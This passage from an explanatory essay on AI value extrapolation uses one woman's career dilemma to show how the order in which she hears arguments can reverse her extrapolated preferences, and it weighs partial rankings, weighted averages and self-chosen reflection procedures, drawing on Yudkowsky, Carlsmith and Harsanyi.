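A, then B: d = 0 + 4 − 2 = 2, so she prefers the job abroad.

B, then A: d = 0 − 4 + 2 = −2, so she prefers to stay.

In both cases she hears the same arguments, knows the same facts and puts the dull job last, but she ranks the two lives above it in opposite orders.

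One could object that she reasons badly, since an argument is no weaker for coming second. Standard probabilistic updating leads to the same beliefs whatever order the evidence comes in, and if she gave each argument its full weight in both orders, d would return to 0. But A and B each give her a reason to reject the other if they are right, so she isn't simply forgetting the second argument or getting bored with it. There is no agreed rule for how much each should weaken the other, and a rule that prevents the order from mattering would already take a position on that.

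An early critic of Yudkowsky's proposal pointed out that people's mood when they hear arguments can influence which ones they come to trust, so we have no particular reason to expect their extrapolated wishes to be coherent. Yudkowsky replied that the AI should act only where those wishes are coherent.

### Keeping what every order agrees on

Following Yudkowsky's reply, the AI could keep only the comparisons that come out the same in every order. In both of the woman's orders, the good job and staying come out better than the dull job. Which of the two comes out best depends on the order, so the AI leaves them unranked against each other. The result is a partial ranking, with the kind of gap that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say utility functions leave out.

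A ranking made this way cannot contain a cycle, as long as each order produces a transitive ranking. If every order puts x above y and y above z, then every order also puts x above z. But the more orders we include, the fewer comparisons are likely to remain. Twenty arguments can come in about 2.4 billion billion orders, and one exception is enough to remove a comparison. Suppose one unusual order makes the woman so bitter that she would rather have the dull job than live near her father. Staying would then no longer rank above the dull job. We could exclude that order, but we would have to explain why bitterness makes her a worse judge.

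Even so, the surviving comparisons may be very useful. Carlsmith points out that his plausible idealised selves may disagree about a great deal, but none of them wants to spend his life eating bricks or torturing cats, so doing these things would be a mistake for him. A defender of Yudkowsky's proposal imagined a thousand copies of a thoughtful person living comfortably together and discussing what an AI should do until a large majority agreed. Slightly different versions of this procedure might lead to very different plans, but he would be happy with a plan chosen at random from these. He may be right that any of them would be much better than what we have now, but that would make the chosen plan acceptable, not necessarily the best.

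### Weighting the orders

To fill the gap, the AI could take an average over the orders. If the order A–B gets weight w and the order B–A gets the rest, the average is

2w − 2(1 − w) = 4w − 2.

The job abroad ranks higher if w is more than a half, and staying ranks higher if w is less. Every life gets one number, so this method always produces a complete ranking. Like Pettigrew's averages, it requires weights and a common scale, in this case for the woman's feelings after the two orders.

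Equal weights seem fair, and they make the two lives tie, but the tie depends on how we count the arguments. Suppose we split A into two parts, A₁ and A₂, and hearing either part first has the same effect as hearing A first. Three arguments can come in six orders, and B comes first in only two of them. With equal weights, the average is now (4 × 2 − 2 × 2)/6 = 0.67, so the job abroad wins, even though the woman has heard nothing new.

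Voting requires no common scale, but with three or more lives the majorities can form a cycle, and then there is no ranking. One participant in the discussion of *What are we assuming about utility functions?* suggested treating an inconsistent person as several agents and combining them as one would combine different people. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi might justify this. He proved in 1955 that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities if the preferences of the group and of each member obey the VNM axioms and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are. The theorem makes averaging look less arbitrary, but it does not supply the weights. It also assumes that the group should have complete preferences, which someone content with a partial ranking would deny.

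### Letting the person choose the procedure

The woman could decide for herself in which order to hear the arguments. If she thinks she tends to be selfish, she might choose to hear B first. The AI would then have a single procedure to follow, and could use the resulting ranking if it is complete. Carlsmith raises three problems with relying on a person's actual attitudes like this. She may be as torn about the procedure as she is about the job. Her wishes about how to reflect are also only wishes, so it is unclear why they should have authority over the rest. And if whatever procedure she picks is automatically right, she can't make a mistake in picking it, yet people do worry about such mistakes. For example, she might reject her chosen procedure after learning that it would make her stop caring about her father.

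We could instead ask which procedure she would choose after reflecting properly, but we would need to know what proper reflection is. If she has heard A first, she prefers the job and may think that A helped her see clearly. If she has heard B first, she may think the same about B. Either order can therefore produce a person who approves of it, and so could a good deal of brainwashing. Carlsmith calls this kind of approval self-ratification and considers it too easy to obtain.

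Adding a further check leads to a regress. If the standard is what ten copies of the woman would want after thinking for a thousand years, one can ask why not a hundred copies or a million years, and whether another group should check their reasoning. The process produces a ranking only if the checking stops somewhere. Practical limits will stop it, but they do not show that the stopping point is ideal.

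A commenter on the essay suggested proceeding by "baby steps", each of which ratifies the next. The woman might begin by getting some sleep, finding out how ill her father is and making sure that nobody is pressuring her, which would put her in a better position to choose the next step. This doesn't require defining the perfect procedure in advance, and Carlsmith agreed that it would be reasonable to defer to a process like this. But the commenter expected the method to lose its value quickly once she had dealt with the most obvious problems, and added that even simple steps involve value judgements, because they can change the balance between her conflicting desires.

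The regress would be harmless if all sensible procedures eventually led to the same ranking. After many more arguments, the woman might find that it no longer mattered whether she had heard A or B first. Smith thought that fully rational people would all want the same things in the same circumstances, and that we have reasons only if this is true. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill are more pessimistic about agreement between people, and put more hope in bargains between people with different values. One person's possible selves have more in common than different people do, so they may converge more, but the definition of reflection doesn't guarantee that they will.

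Another forum member expected reflection to be fairly stable at first and then to diverge. If people became somewhat cleverer and better informed, their values might all move in roughly the same direction, but with much greater powers of thought, they might end up with different values. He would therefore stop at a moderate level of improvement. That seems prudent, but the woman's two lives may differ only in which of those final values they lead to, and then the choice of where to stop determines the ranking.

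Carlsmith concludes that a person cannot leave all of this to her idealised selves. She can treat them as advisers, but she has to decide which ones to trust more, and that decision partly creates her values instead of discovering them. He admits he has not worked out how such a choice could avoid being arbitrary. On his view, the woman could complete her ranking by deciding to be someone who puts her father first. Until she decides, an AI that knew how she would respond to every argument in every order would still not know which of the two lives to rank higher.
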